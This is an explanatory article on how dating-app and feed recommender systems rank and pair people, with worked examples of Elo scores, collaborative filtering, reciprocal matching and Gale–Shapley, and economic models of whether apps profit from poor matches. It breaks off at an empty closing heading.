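# How dating and engagement algorithms select and shape people: preferences, partners and the claim of selective breeding

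## What it means to say that an algorithm selects and shapes people

Dating apps and social media feeds both run on recommender systems, software that chooses and orders what a user sees, such as other users or video clips, usually by predicting how the user will respond. The companies say these systems help people find what they already like. Critics reply that the systems change how people behave, what they want and whom they end up with, and a few claim that dating apps breed humans.

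Nadia, an invented user, opens a dating app and swipes through forty profiles, right for yes and left for no. The app records each swipe along with her location. *Making Your Match* (Parsons, 2021), an article for the Computer History Museum, describes how Tinder's software turned such records into recommendations. The software relied on location, gave priority to people who were active at that moment, and compared users with one another. If Nadia liked several profiles that similar users had also liked, it showed her more of those users' favourites.

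At ten she switches to a video feed. She chooses little there except when to move on, but that is enough for the software to make predictions. It records how many seconds she watches each clip and whether she replays it, likes it or sends it to a friend. It uses these records to predict how she will react to clips she has not seen, and plays one that scores high.

On a dating app, "selects" has two meanings, because the software chooses which men to show Nadia and also which men will see her profile, whereas the feed only chooses what she sees. To help decide who sees a profile, some apps have used a desirability score, a number that estimates how often other users will like it.

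### Objectives, proxies and two kinds of preference

A recommender system's objective is the measure its makers built it to raise, such as clicks, time spent, mutual likes or revenue. Nadia's own goal is probably none of these. In SSRS's *Online Dating 2026* (2026), a poll of 2,012 American adults, 58% of those who had ever used a dating site or app said their main reason was to find an exclusive partner. An app cannot easily observe whether Nadia is happy with somebody two years from now, because if things go well she will have deleted it by then. Its makers need a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure.

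The most convenient proxies are forms of engagement, meaning recorded activity on the platform: clicks, likes, swipes, messages, time spent and return visits. Some are better than others. A long exchange of messages between two people is probably decent evidence that they will meet, but an hour of swiping may only mean that the user hasn't found anyone.

A system that works from engagement relies on revealed preferences, which are what a person's choices suggest she wants. Stated preferences are what she says she wants when asked. In the SSRS poll, 51% of people who had used dating sites or apps said that similar family values were very important in a match, and only 9% said so of a similar income. Yet Wang complains in *Algorithmic Colonization of Love* that a swipe judges a profile picture. Choices reveal what people want only among the options on the screen, and only as far as the screen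 describes them. A photograph carries almost no information about family values, so people can sincerely want a match who shares theirs and still swipe on faces.

### Optimising without intending

An optimiser is a process that searches for the choices scoring highest on a stated measure. It needs no intention or understanding. A very simple feed might score each clip for Nadia like this:

score = P(she finishes it) + 5 × P(she shares it)

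Here P is a predicted probability, and someone at the company chose the 5 because they judged one share to be worth five completed views. Suppose she has a 60% chance of finishing clip A and a 2% chance of sharing it, while for clip B the chances are 40% and 8%. Clip A scores 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70. Clip B scores 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80, so it plays first, although she is less likely to finish it. With a weight of 1 instead of 5, clip A would score 0.62 and clip B 0.48, so clip A would play first.

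This is optimisation in a limited sense. The software uses estimated scores to choose which existing clips to show one person over the next few minutes. In this simple form, it has no model of Nadia's life and no plan for it. Engineers run a slower search by giving two versions of the software to two random groups of users, waiting, and keeping the version with the better figures. If one version wins because its users have become more restless, the engineers may keep it without learning why it won.

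An algorithm can have an effect at either level without anyone intending it. For example, a route planner designed only to find the fastest road can change a village by sending thousands of drivers through it. Intent matters a good deal for blame, but it has no bearing on whether an effect exists. Equally, the fact that a feed is an optimiser does not show that it has changed anybody.

### Four effects

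*Filtering* is a change in what people see. One respondent to Parsons's informal survey reported seeing a feed full of Asian men after swiping on one. Tinder says that its algorithm does not store information about race, but a system could produce this pattern without it by grouping users who swipe similarly. Wang points out that Tinder's users decide which way to swipe, but only on the profiles its algorithm shows them.

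*Training* here means a change in what users do, not the training of the model. Another of Parsons's respondents found that Hinge, a rival app, quickly narrowed its suggestions to one type of person, so the respondent deliberately liked a varied set of profiles to keep seeing varied people. The app's responses changed how this person swiped, but not their existing taste for variety.

*Preference shift* is a change in what a user wants, as distinct from a change in what the system has recorded about those wants. Suppose Nadia at first cares mostly about conversation, then spends a year swiping on photographs. If looks now matter more to her even when a friend introduces her to someone at dinner, and the swiping is the reason, the app has shifted her preference. Wang believes that something like this happens, and argues that the swipe fosters a dating culture centred on appearance and affects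 the emotion of love itself. The argument is philosophical, built on Jürgen Habermas's account of how money and administrative power intrude on personal life. It gives a reason to look for a preference shift but does not measure one.

*Reproduction* concerns who has children, and with whom. Shelly and Larry Beaser met in 1966 through an early computer dating service, and Parsons mentions that their daughter later met her own partner through Match.com. If the computer had paired Shelly with someone else, that daughter would very probably not exist. A matching program can easily affect reproduction in this sense, but changing the inherited traits of a population is much harder.

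A researcher has to look for each of these effects separately, because one can occur without the others. Logs of the profiles on Nadia's screen can establish filtering, but not whether she did anything differently as a result. A change in her swiping can establish training, but her wants may have stayed the same, as the Hinge user's case illustrates. To show a preference shift, a researcher has to measure, outside the app, what people want before and after using it, and compare them with a group who did not use it.

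*The demography of swiping right* (Potarca, 2020) used a 2018 Swiss survey of 3,245 respondents who had met their partner in the previous ten years. Women who had met their partner through a dating app reported stronger desires and intentions to have children than women who had met theirs offline. This finding comes from one country and concerns plans rather than births, and it does not show that the apps strengthened those plans. Potarca suggests that people who already want a lasting relationship, especially women, may use the apps' large supply of candidates to look for one. She also warns that app users may differ from other people in ways a survey cannot fully correct for.

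The four effects need not occur in order. An app that only determines which strangers meet could change who has children with whom without changing what anyone wants. Inferring an algorithm's effects from outcomes is also unreliable. Tinder has pointed to data showing that interracial marriage in the United States increased after the app appeared. Parsons answers that the rate had already been rising for fifty years, and that if Tinder did contribute, it may have done so by giving people access to a wider circle rather than through the way its algorithm works.

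### From punch cards to swiping

Between 1965 and the 2010s, computer dating moved a long way from matching people on stated preferences towards matching them on revealed ones. Operation Match, the first computer dating service in the United States and the one that introduced the Beasers, began in 1965 and used an IBM 7090 to match people from their answers to a long questionnaire. According to Parsons, it asked about social class, "sexual attitudes", family income, intelligence, attractiveness and body weight. *The Overlooked and the Overstudied*, a 2025 review of qualitative research on online dating, dates one of the earliest dating websites, Kiss.com, to 1994, and Match.com followed in 1995. Visitors to the early sites browsed personal advertisements, and Wang describes the profiles they saw as a more or less random group. Questionnaires then returned, with algorithms that predicted suitable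 pairs from the answers. Smartphones brought Grindr in 2009, which suggested gay men in the immediate area, and Tinder in 2012. Swipe-based apps dropped the lengthy forms and personality tests, as Potarca notes, and users swiped on little more than pictures.

### How many couples meet this way

Rosenfeld, Thomas and Hausen (2019) provide the best-known figures on how couples meet in *Disintermediating your friends*. They asked national samples of American adults in 2009 and 2017 to write the story of how they met their partner, then coded the stories. About 39% of heterosexual couples who met in 2017 had met online, up from 2% in 1995. Over the same years, the share who met through friends fell from 33% to 20%, and the share who met through family fell from 15% to 7%. Among same-sex couples who met in 2017, about 65% had met online. Friends and parents also filtered whom a person met, but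 online services now do more of that filtering. In the 2017 survey, nearly nine in ten of the heterosexual couples who met online had been strangers with no previous connection.

The widely cited 39% figure is shaky because it comes from a small sample. *Are most couples meeting online now*, by a blogger who writes as nuancepill, counts only 60 heterosexual respondents in the 2017 survey who met their partner that year. If we treat those 60 as a simple random sample, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way. The same blogger tabulated another national survey, from August 2022, in which 26% of people who had met their partner within the past year, and 30% of those who had met one to three years earlier, had done so through online dating. These are an anonymous writer's own tabulations and deserve some caution, but an industry survey gives a similar figure. *Dating apps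 account for over a quarter of U.S. marriages in 2025*, from Global Dating Insights, reports a figure of roughly 27% from The Knot, a wedding-planning company, for couples who married in 2025. A fair reading is that between a quarter and two fifths of recent American couples met online. The long rise is not in doubt, since Rosenfeld and colleagues tested it on more than 5,000 couples.

Elsewhere the shares are mostly lower. In *Meeting partners online is related to lower relationship satisfaction and love*, Kowal, Sorokowski and colleagues (2025) surveyed 6,646 partnered people in 50 countries and found that 16% had met their partner online. The share was 21% for relationships that began after 2010, according to the University of Stirling's *Couples who meet online are less happy in love* (2025), and ranged from 8% in Ghana to 33% in Poland, according to the Institute for Family Studies'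 *Couples around the world who met in real life are happier*. In Britain, YouGov (2026) found in July that one in nine current or most recent relationships began through dating apps, rising to about one in five among people in their thirties. The British figure is low partly because almost half of current relationships there have lasted more than twenty years, so they began before Tinder existed.

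"Met online" is also a wider category than "met through a dating site or app". Statistics Netherlands' *More and more people access the internet to find partners* reports that just over 13% of Dutch couples who moved in together between 2008 and 2013 had met online, and only about half of those had met on dating sites. In the United States, Rosenfeld and colleagues attribute at least half of the growth in online meeting from 2010 to 2017 to phone apps.

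*The Overlooked and the Overstudied* puts the number of users worldwide at more than 384 million. That figure is second-hand and depends heavily on what counts as a user, so it is little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate. The American numbers are firmer. SSRS found in January 2026 that 37% of adults had ever used a dating site or app and that 6% were currently using one, including 10% of people under thirty and 2% of those fifty and over. Growth may have stopped, since the share who had ever used one was 37% in 2024 and 39% in 2025, according to SSRS's *The Public and Online Dating 2026 Topline* (2026). In the autumn of 2026 The Straits Times' *Gen Z is ready to mingle, but wary of AI playing Cupid* reported that Match Group, which owns Tinder and Hinge, was adding group dates and in-person events to stem a decline in users, and that its competitor Bumble had agreed to be sold for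 less than a tenth of its peak value.

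## How dating apps score, rank and pair people

A large dating app has far more profiles than anyone will look at, so its software must rank them. Four methods come up repeatedly in company statements and research. Elo scoring rates how popular a profile is with users in general, while collaborative filtering predicts whether one user will like another. Reciprocal recommendation combines the predictions for both people in a pair. The Gale–Shapley algorithm pairs all users at once.

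### Elo scores

Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physicist and chess master, devised a rating system that predicts the result of a chess game from the difference between the players' ratings. A dating version can treat each showing of a profile as a game, which the profile wins if the viewer likes it and loses if the viewer passes. The software first calculates an expected score:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((V − P) / 400))

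Here P is the profile's rating and V is the viewer's. E lies between 0 and 1 and serves as the predicted chance of a like. After the swipe, the software updates the rating:

new P = P + K × (S − E)

S is 1 for a like and 0 for a pass, and K sets how far a single swipe can move the rating. A like from a higher-rated user adds more points. Suppose K is 32, Ben's profile is rated 1400, and the app shows it to Nadia, who is rated 1600. The expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^0.5), or 0.24. If Nadia likes Ben, he gains 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points. If she passes, he loses about 8. If she were rated 1200 instead, he would gain only about 8 points for a like and lose about 24 for a pass.

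Chess ratings need some adapting for dating. Elo's formula gives equally rated players an even chance of winning, but few people like as many as half the profiles they see. *Price of Anarchy in Algorithmic Matching of Romantic Partners* (2019) also cites evidence that women on Tinder are much more selective than men. If viewers with the same rating as Ben like him 10% of the time, he and everyone in his position lose about 13 points per showing on average. A working version would need to assume a lower chance of a like. Its designers would also have to decide whether Nadia's own rating should change when she swipes, as a chess opponent's does after a game.

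Tinder never published its formula, but it confirmed in 2016 that it scored its users. It showed Austin Carr, a reporter for Fast Company, his own score, 946, which Tinder described as the "upper end of average", according to Business Insider's summary of his article. Sean Rad, then the chief executive, told Carr that the score depended on much more than the number of right swipes. Jonathan Badeen, the head of product, compared it to the video game Warcraft, in which a player earns more points against a high-scoring opponent. That description fits the Elo formula, but it also fits many others.

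Reports differ on how Tinder used the score. Business Insider took it to be mainly an internal analytics tool, but Fast Company wrote that it helped Tinder sort its users to produce better matches, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Tinder plays cupid, only showing you people it thinks deserve your unattractiveness* (2016).

In March 2019 Tinder announced that it no longer relied on Elo. It said its new system adjusted a user's potential matches every time somebody liked or rejected that user's profile, with any change in the order appearing within about a day. Engadget's *Tinder ditches its hidden desirability scores* (2019) said this sounded very similar to the old system. The suspicion is reasonable, because software that responds to each like has to keep some record of how people react to a profile, though that record need not be a single number.

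A single score for each person can't reflect differences in taste. If Nadia likes hikers and Priya likes pianists, no overall ranking of men can be right for both.

### Collaborative filtering

Collaborative filtering predicts one user's likes from the likes of similar users. Suppose Nadia has liked Ben, Carl and Dev, while Priya has liked Carl, Dev and Emil. Between them they have liked four men, and both have liked two of the four, so their similarity is 2/4, or 0.5. Ruth has liked only Dev and Emil, so her similarity to Nadia is 0.25. Zoe has liked only Emil and Farid, so hers is 0.

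The software predicts whether Nadia will like Emil by averaging her similarity to the three women who liked him: (0.5 + 0.25 + 0) / 3 = 0.25. Only Zoe liked Farid, and her similarity to Nadia is 0, so he scores 0 and Nadia sees Emil first. The software uses no information about either man's face, job or sense of humour, and Farid may suit Nadia perfectly well despite his score. The software also has no likes to compare when a user is new.

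Xia, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Reciprocal Recommendation System for Online Dating*, used this measure of shared interest and a second one that treats two people as similar if the same users write to them. They tested several versions on two months of records from a large Chinese dating site, covering 200,000 users and around two million messages. Collaborative filtering did much better than methods that compared profile details such as age, height and education. The best version for men was based on the men's own preferences, while the best version for women was based on which men were likely to be interested in them.

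The accuracy was modest. Most of the methods placed the people who had replied to a user's messages in the top 30% to 50% of the list, whereas a random order would put them halfway down on average. The researchers tested their methods on old messages, so they could not measure how users would have responded to the new recommendations.

Larger apps often use a model instead of comparing users directly. In matrix factorisation, a common type, the software gives each user one short list of numbers for taste and another for appeal. It predicts whether Nadia will like Emil by combining her taste numbers with his appeal numbers. The software adjusts everyone's numbers until such predictions closely match the recorded likes, then uses the numbers to predict likes between people who have never seen each other. The numbers need not correspond to any trait a person could name.

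*Reciprocal Recommender Systems*, a 2020 survey by Palomares, Porcel and colleagues, reports that preferences inferred from users' activity predict much better than the ones users state. The comparison somewhat favours inferred preferences, because the researchers are predicting more activity on the same site. It doesn't test whether Nadia would be happier with a man who fits her stated preferences.

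### Reciprocal recommendation

A film recommendation succeeds if the viewer likes the film. A dating recommendation needs two people to like each other, so the software makes a prediction in each direction and combines them. Suppose Nadia has a 90% chance of liking Ben, who has only a 5% chance of liking her. With Carl the chance is 40% each way. The methods that Palomares and colleagues describe treat these pairs quite differently:

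| Way of combining the two chances | Nadia and Ben (0.9 and 0.05) | Nadia and Carl (0.4 and 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.045 | 0.16 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.095 | 0.40 |
| Geometric mean | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.475 | 0.40 |

The product is the easiest to interpret because it is the chance of a match if both people see each other's profiles and decide independently. For Nadia, that chance is 4.5% with Ben and 16% with Carl. The harmonic mean, 2 / (1/a + 1/b), is not a probability, but it stays close to the lower of the two numbers and so penalises one-sided interest. The arithmetic mean ranks Ben first, even though Nadia is less likely to match with him.

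Palomares and colleagues favour the harmonic mean, which beat the arithmetic and geometric means in an earlier experiment. They object that a product does not represent its two inputs well. The two methods can rank pairs differently, so the choice depends on the app's objective. The product is 0.27 for a pair at 0.9 and 0.3, against 0.25 for a pair at 0.5 and 0.5, but the harmonic mean is higher for the balanced pair, at 0.50 against 0.45. An app designed only to maximise matches should use the product, provided that its probabilities are accurate.

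Neither method prevents crowding. If thousands of women have a good predicted score with Emil, he goes to the top of thousands of lists, gets more messages than he can read, and ignores most of them. Tomita, Togashi and Moriwaki (2022), in *Matching Theory-based Recommender Systems in Online Dating*, describe an attempt to deal with this at tapple, a Japanese app with more than seven million registered users. They took a formula from the economics of marriage:

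match score = e^((a + b) / 2) × √(u × w)

Here a and b are the two predicted preferences, each between 0 and 1, and u and w are the two people's chances of ending up unmatched. The software calculates these chances for all users together, so that each person's match probabilities and chance of ending up unmatched add up to 1. Someone in high demand has a small chance of ending up unmatched, which lowers their score with everyone.

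Suppose Nadia has the same mutual preference with Emil as with Farid, but Emil has a 4% chance of ending up unmatched and Farid has a 36% chance. The square roots are 0.2 and 0.6, so Farid's score is three times Emil's. The preference part of the formula can only range from 1 to about 2.7, so with these numbers Emil could not overtake Farid however much he and Nadia liked each other. This is a strong correction for popularity, which a developer might well want to soften. Tomita and colleagues describe work in progress and give no results for users. They also point out that, with millions of users, scoring every pair would take too much computation, so the software has to approximate.

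Researchers are still improving these methods. *MODE* (2026) tests a new one in simulations with data from a large dating platform. With 1,000 users on each side, it produced over 10% more expected matches than any other tested method that doesn't use randomness. With 200 on each side, it did slightly worse than two methods that do.

### The Gale–Shapley algorithm

In 1962 the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published a procedure for pairing two equal groups so that the result is stable. A set of couples is stable if no two people would both rather have each other than the partners they have. Suppose six people rank each other like this:

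| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | Ben | Carl | Dev |
| Priya | Carl | Dev | Ben |
| Ruth | Dev | Ben | Carl |
| Ben | Priya | Ruth | Nadia |
| Carl | Ruth | Nadia | Priya |
| Dev | Nadia | Priya | Ruth |

One side proposes, in this example the women. Each woman proposes to her first choice. A man with several offers keeps the one he prefers for now and rejects the rest, and each rejected woman proposes to the next man on her list. Here Nadia proposes to Ben, Priya to Carl and Ruth to Dev. Each man has one offer, so he keeps it and the procedure stops.

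Every woman now has her first choice and every man has his last. The result is still stable, because no woman prefers another man. If the men propose instead, they all get their first choices and the women get their last. In a third stable arrangement, all six get their second choice, but neither version of the algorithm produces it. The algorithm always gives the proposing side its best stable result and the other side its worst.

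Hinge applied this algorithm to a daily "most compatible" suggestion, according to Axios' *The inhumanity of automated matchmaking* (2019). A spokesperson told Fortune in 2024 that the company combines it with machine learning, which predicts whom people will prefer from their past likes.

Machine learning is essential because Gale and Shapley's procedure starts from complete rankings, which no app has. Nadia cannot rank fifty thousand men she has never seen, so the app has to estimate her list, and a small mistake can affect other people's matches. Suppose it wrongly ranks Carl above Ben for her. Nadia and Priya now both propose to Carl, who keeps Nadia. Priya then proposes to Dev, who drops Ruth for her, and Ruth ends up with Ben, so one error about Nadia's preferences has changed all three couples. In this example everyone still gets their second choice, but there is no reason to expect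 that in general.

Nadia can also ignore her "most compatible" man and keep scrolling, whereas a hospital matching scheme can bind people to its result. Users may get close to the Gale–Shapley result without using the algorithm. *Price of Anarchy in Algorithmic Matching of Romantic Partners* summarises a study of one dating site in which researchers estimated users' preferences and found that the actual matches were close to the algorithm's predictions.

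### Which profiles to show, and who may write first

An app that can estimate who likes whom must still decide when to show each profile. Ignacio Rios, Daniela Saban and Fanyin Zheng studied this decision with an American dating platform that had roughly 800,000 users. Most users saw only three profiles a day, though some paying users saw up to nine.

The platform's old selection method relied heavily on stated preferences and broad assumptions, such as that graduates want to date other graduates. The researchers' new method estimated individual tastes more finely, accounted for how likely the other person was to return a like, and showed less active users less often.

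The more matches people had recently had, the less likely they were to like the next profile. *Cupid's Code*, an article for Stanford's business school (Gilbert, 2022), reports that each additional match lowered the probability of a new like by 8% to 15%. If Nadia would normally like Carl with a probability of 0.40, one recent match might lower that to about 0.35, so it may be better to show her Carl's profile in a week when she has had no matches. The cause is uncertain, but Imperial College London's account of the study suggests that people with many matches may feel overwhelmed, or may feel more attractive and become pickier.

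The team first ran simulations with six months of data from Houston, Austin and Dallas. The platform then used the new method in Houston for a week while the researchers compared its users with those in the other two cities. Matches rose by at least 27%. This is decent evidence that ordering affects how many matches people get, although something else in Houston that week could have affected the result. According to Imperial College London's account, a precise controlled experiment was impossible. The trial covered only heterosexual users and measured matches rather than relationships. Because the platform made all the changes at once, we can't tell how much of the increase came from the adjustment for recent matches.

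Saban also worked with Yash Kanoria of Columbia Business School on a mathematical model of who may make first contact. The model allows for more men than women, as on many heterosexual apps. When men cannot write first, they face less rejection and become slightly more selective. That leaves more options for other men, so men as a group do better. The rule makes little difference to women's success. Hiding scores for users' "quality" helps everyone in the model, because people stop holding out for highly rated partners who never answer.

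The counterintuitive finding about men depends on a very simple imaginary market. *Designing Approximately Optimal Search on Matching Platforms* (Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues, 2021) explains that Kanoria and Saban's model has identical people on one side and only two types, high and low quality, on the other. The main obstacle for users in the model is the effort of inspecting candidates. In real life, women differ from each other and so do men.

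Immorlica and colleagues built a richer model with many types of people, in which the platform chooses how often each type meets each other type. If sports fans only marry other sports fans, the platform should not introduce them to outdoor enthusiasts. But people turn down acceptable partners when they expect to meet better ones, so the platform may do more good overall by never offering those better partners to some users. Finding the ideal plan is computationally intractable, but the researchers found a simple one that always achieves at least a quarter of the best possible total benefit, and often much more in simulations. The simple plan severely restricts users' choices, so offering fewer choices need not make the outcome worse.

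### What the companies disclose

Tinder gives the fullest public description of its method. It calls activity on the app the most important factor. It also considers location, age and gender preferences, stated interests, and the photos a user has liked before. If Nadia likes pictures of people at festivals, she should see more profiles with such pictures, and her own profile should go to more men who have liked photos similar to hers. Tinder also considers all the profiles in the area and how often people like or reject each one.

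These statements come from the company and omit the weights, so outsiders can't tell whether a popular but distant man ranks above an unpopular neighbour. It is safe to infer that Tinder still estimates popularity in some form, because it says it counts likes and rejections. Engadget's reporter also inferred that rewarding activity helps the company's revenue, but that would not show that it produces good matches.

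Hinge has named its algorithm and the data it learns from. Justin McLeod, its founder and then chief executive, denied in a video for Fortune that the app has an "attractiveness score". This could well be literally true, because software that predicts each pair's likes separately does not need to store an overall score. But anyone with access to the predictions could calculate one by averaging them. In its statement to Fortune, Hinge also did not specify which side proposes, the detail that determined who got their first choice in the example above.

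Bumble became known for letting only women send the first message in heterosexual matches. In 2024, the company began letting women post a question for men to answer instead. Users can see who may message first, but they can't tell from that how Bumble orders profiles.

Newer products are meant to take over more of the search. Match Group told investors in late 2025 that Tinder was testing a feature called Chemistry in New Zealand and Australia. Chemistry recommends people based on a user's answers to questions and, with permission, the photos on their phone. Marketplace's *How dating apps hope to win users back* (2026) reports that Grindr has launched Edge, a $120-a-month service that uses AI to assess how compatible two profiles are and recommend dates. George Arison, Grindr's chief executive, likens it to a concierge. Hinge's AI chat feature only suggests ways to start a conversation.

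An AI matchmaker may extract more information from a profile than older software could. For instance, a language model could detect that two people describe the same kind of weekend in different words. This can improve its recommendations only if profiles contain the information that determines compatibility.

### Predicting compatibility

Immorlica and colleagues assumed in their model that part of compatibility only appears when two people meet. Samantha Joel, Paul Eastwick and Eli Finkel tested something close to this in *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (2017). Participants completed more than 100 measures of their traits and partner preferences, then went to speed-dating events where they had a four-minute date with every participant of the opposite sex. The researchers used random forests, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, to predict who would desire whom.

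Researchers have divided one person's desire for another into three parts: how highly the first person rates people in general, how highly people in general rate the second, and what is specific to the pair. Suppose the average rating at an event is 5 out of 10. Nadia usually gives 1 point less than average and Ben usually gets 2 points more, so we would expect her to give him a 6. If she gives him an 8, the extra 2 points are specific to Nadia and Ben. This third part is what people usually mean by compatibility.

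The random forests predicted 4% to 18% of the variation in how much people desired others in general, and 7% to 27% of the variation in how much others desired them. They predicted none of the variation specific to particular pairs. The questionnaires could therefore be used to partly predict who would be popular, as an Elo score does, but not who would suit whom.

This result casts doubt on services that match people by questionnaire, but it does not settle the question for apps. The samples were small, the dates lasted four minutes, and the researchers did not have photographs, messages or thousands of past swipes. Collaborative filtering can predict some individual differences in whom people like on a screen, but it is unclear how well those predictions hold once people meet.

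Joel, Eastwick and colleagues later pooled data from 43 studies of more than 11,000 established couples in *Machine learning uncovers the most robust self-report predictors of relationship quality* (2020). People's reports about the relationship itself, such as how committed they thought their partner was, predicted up to 45% of the variation in its quality at the start of a study. Their individual characteristics, such as life satisfaction and depression, predicted up to 21%. The partner's characteristics and reports added nothing once the researchers knew how a person felt about the relationship, and hardly anything predicted whether it would get better or worse. An app choosing between strangers cannot use the best of these predictors, because there is no relationship yet to ask about.

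Stated preferences do, however, carry some information about individual fit. *A worldwide test of the predictive validity of ideal partner preference matching* (Eastwick and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 10,358 people in 43 countries and found that they rated partners more highly when those partners fitted their stated ideals across 35 traits. The standardised effect was 0.19, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It fell to 0.11 after the researchers accounted for traits that almost everyone wants, such as kindness. A matchmaker with enough users might therefore gain a little from stated preferences, but not enough to identify someone's ideal partner.

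Companies have better data than any of these researchers and could run a stronger test. They would need to guard against the effect of the recommendation itself. Axios mentions a 2016 study in which people were especially enthusiastic about partners a system had picked for them. A fair trial would introduce some pairs the software rates highly and others chosen at random, without telling anyone which kind of pair they were in, and ask them all a year later whether they were still together.

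## Whether a dating company profits from poor matches

A customer who finds a lasting partner on a dating app has no further use for it. From this, Leiken (2026), in *Match Group Doesn't Want You to Find Love*, concludes that dating companies are really in the business of keeping people on the app. Her argument is a common one, and it comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. People who find a partner leave the app.
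2. The company's revenue comes from people who stay.
3. The company controls who meets whom.
4. So the company earns more by matching people badly.

The assumption that matched people leave holds mostly for users who want an exclusive partner. People who want casual dates may come back because the last one went well. Couples also split up, so a customer who leaves may return. INSEAD Knowledge's *Do Dating Apps Really Want You to Find Love?* cites a survey of 500 dating app users by SimpleTexting, a marketing firm, in which 36% said they had found a relationship of at least six months through an app.

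Most users of some dating apps pay nothing. Fewer than 10% of Grindr's users subscribe, but Marketplace reports that they bring in more than 80% of its revenue. When a non-paying user leaves, the company loses some advertising income and a profile that subscribers might have wanted to see. It therefore has more financial reason to delay a subscriber's departure than a non-paying user's.

Companies only partly control matching, since users still decide whom to like. Matches rose in the Houston trial when the platform changed how it chose profiles, so a company could presumably lower them too. For example, it could show Nadia men who are unlikely to like her back. Keeping her ideal partner from her would be much harder because, as the speed-dating study suggests, the company probably doesn't know who he is.

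Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because people also leave when they are fed up.

### What a delay is worth

Suppose Nadia pays a dating company 20 at the start of each month. Each month she has probability q of finding a partner and probability d of quitting in frustration. She stays for 1/(q + d) months on average, so the company can expect to earn 20/(q + d) from her.

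| Monthly chance of finding a partner (q) | Monthly chance of quitting (d) | Expected revenue | Chance of finding a partner before quitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 133 | 67% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 200 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 100 | 25% |

If the company halves Nadia's chance of finding a partner and she doesn't become more likely to quit, it earns 50% more from her. If worse matching also triples her chance of quitting, the company earns 25% less than it did with better matching. In this example, bad matching is more profitable only if it lowers her chance of finding a partner by more percentage points than it raises her chance of quitting. The price is realistic, as Match Group reported average monthly revenue of $20.58 per paying user in the third quarter of 2025.

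Recommendations from happy couples offset the gain from bad matching less than one might expect. Suppose each user who finds a partner brings in half a new paying user on average, and the new users behave just as Nadia does. Counting everyone who eventually joins this way, the company earns 200 with good matching and 267 with bad matching, if d stays at 0.05. Recommendations cancel out the gain from bad matching only when each user who finds a partner brings in one new paying user on average. This calculation ignores frustrated users, who may put their friends off the app.

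The example treats the price as fixed and assumes that couples never come back. It also ignores that users might expect a long search and refuse to pay for it. Economic models that include these factors lead to different conclusions about what the company should do.

### Models in which bad matching pays

The model in *Price of Anarchy in Algorithmic Matching of Romantic Partners* scores the quality of each match from 0 to 1. Users with a worthless match give up on the site, and users with a perfect match no longer need it, so neither group returns. Between these extremes, the chance of returning rises and then falls as quality increases. In one of the paper's examples, that chance is u(1 − u), where u is the quality of the match. A user would then have a 9% chance of returning after a match of quality 0.9 and a 25% chance after one of quality 0.5, so a company that cared only about returning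 users would offer the worse match.

With this curve, a self-interested site in the model still gives its users at least 18% of the total match quality they could have had, however many users it has. This is the worst case, so typical losses could be much smaller. The model has no prices, and the site's only aim is to have users return. This comes close to assuming the conflict of interest, so the model's main contribution is to limit how much match quality users could lose because of it.

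The team then ran an experiment in which slot machines stood in for partners. Six people at a time played for ten rounds, split between two algorithms. In each round they could keep their machine, ask for another, or quit and collect 6 cents for every round left. One algorithm assigned machines to maximise the players' total payoff. The other learned to maximise requests for a new machine, and got at least 50% more of them. Its players earned less than they would have with randomly assigned machines, and in some conditions only half as much as players under the first algorithm, but they did not quit noticeably more often. Where good machines were scarcest, they earned on average exactly what they could have had by quitting, although the algorithm had no information about that payment.

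This shows that software can learn by trial and error how much disappointment people will tolerate. But the players were risking only a few cents in a short game, and could not switch to a rival matchmaker or warn the next group.

Gieselmann (2025), in *(Mis-)Matchmaker*, adds prices by modelling a monopoly app that charges users for each period of searching. In the model, everyone agrees on who is desirable, and the app knows how desirable each user is. Users see one recommendation per period and can accept it or keep looking.

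Suppose a match between two highly desirable people is worth 400 to each, a mixed match is worth 200 to each, and a match between two less desirable people is worth 100 to each. Three less desirable people join for every highly desirable one. If the company can set each user's fee individually, it charges highly desirable users 400 and less desirable users 100, immediately pairs everyone with someone of their own type, and earns 700 from every four newcomers.

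Now suppose that it can only charge everyone 50 per period. Pairing people at once would earn it just 200. Instead, it shows highly desirable users someone of their own type only one time in four, and shows the others someone of their own type one time in two. The highly desirable users turn down the rest, search for four periods on average and pay 200 each. The others search for two periods and pay 100 each. The company earns 500, and nobody has a reason to behave differently. By waiting, highly desirable users can expect 400 minus 200 in fees, exactly what they would get by settling for someone less desirable. The others just about break even. (These figures ignore the chance that people leave for unrelated reasons.)

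The company wastes people's time in this example because it cannot charge them what a good match is worth. Gieselmann finds that with other mixes of users, the company also creates badly matched couples. Advertising can have a similar effect. Showing twice as many ads in one sitting does not double the income, so the company may earn more by showing fewer ads at a time over a longer search. Monthly fees are even more profitable when users are overconfident, because such users underestimate how long they will search and how much they will spend.

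Her assumption about prices is fairly realistic. She notes that Apple caps purchases inside an app at $999.99, while traditional matchmakers charge more than ten times that. Personal pricing also carries legal risk. Tinder used to charge different prices according to age, and in 2025 Match Group announced a settlement of a decade-old lawsuit over it. A company also plausibly knows how desirable its users are, because it can count the likes they receive, and this strategy doesn't require it to know who is compatible. The weakest assumption is that users have no other app to go to.

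*Search, Matching, and Online Platforms* (Antler, Bird and Fershtman, 2024) models a monopoly app whose customers can return, unlike those in Gieselmann's model, who leave for good once they pair up. Users differ in taste, and the app can rule out some poor fits but not all. The first search is free. A couple leaves the app after meeting and gradually learns how well matched they are. If the fit is poor, they may split up, and each then pays a fee to search again.

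Suppose the fee is 30. If one match in four lasts, the average user has three failed relationships and pays 90. If half of all matches last, the average user has one and pays 30. Better information about fit therefore reduces the company's profit. Faster introductions raise it, because people are more willing to leave a mediocre partner when they can find another quickly. An app run this way would provide plenty of first dates, so a user who gets many can't conclude that the company wants the relationships to last. Users in this model still gain from faster introductions, and the company also lowers its fee if they are patient enough.

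### Models in which good matching pays

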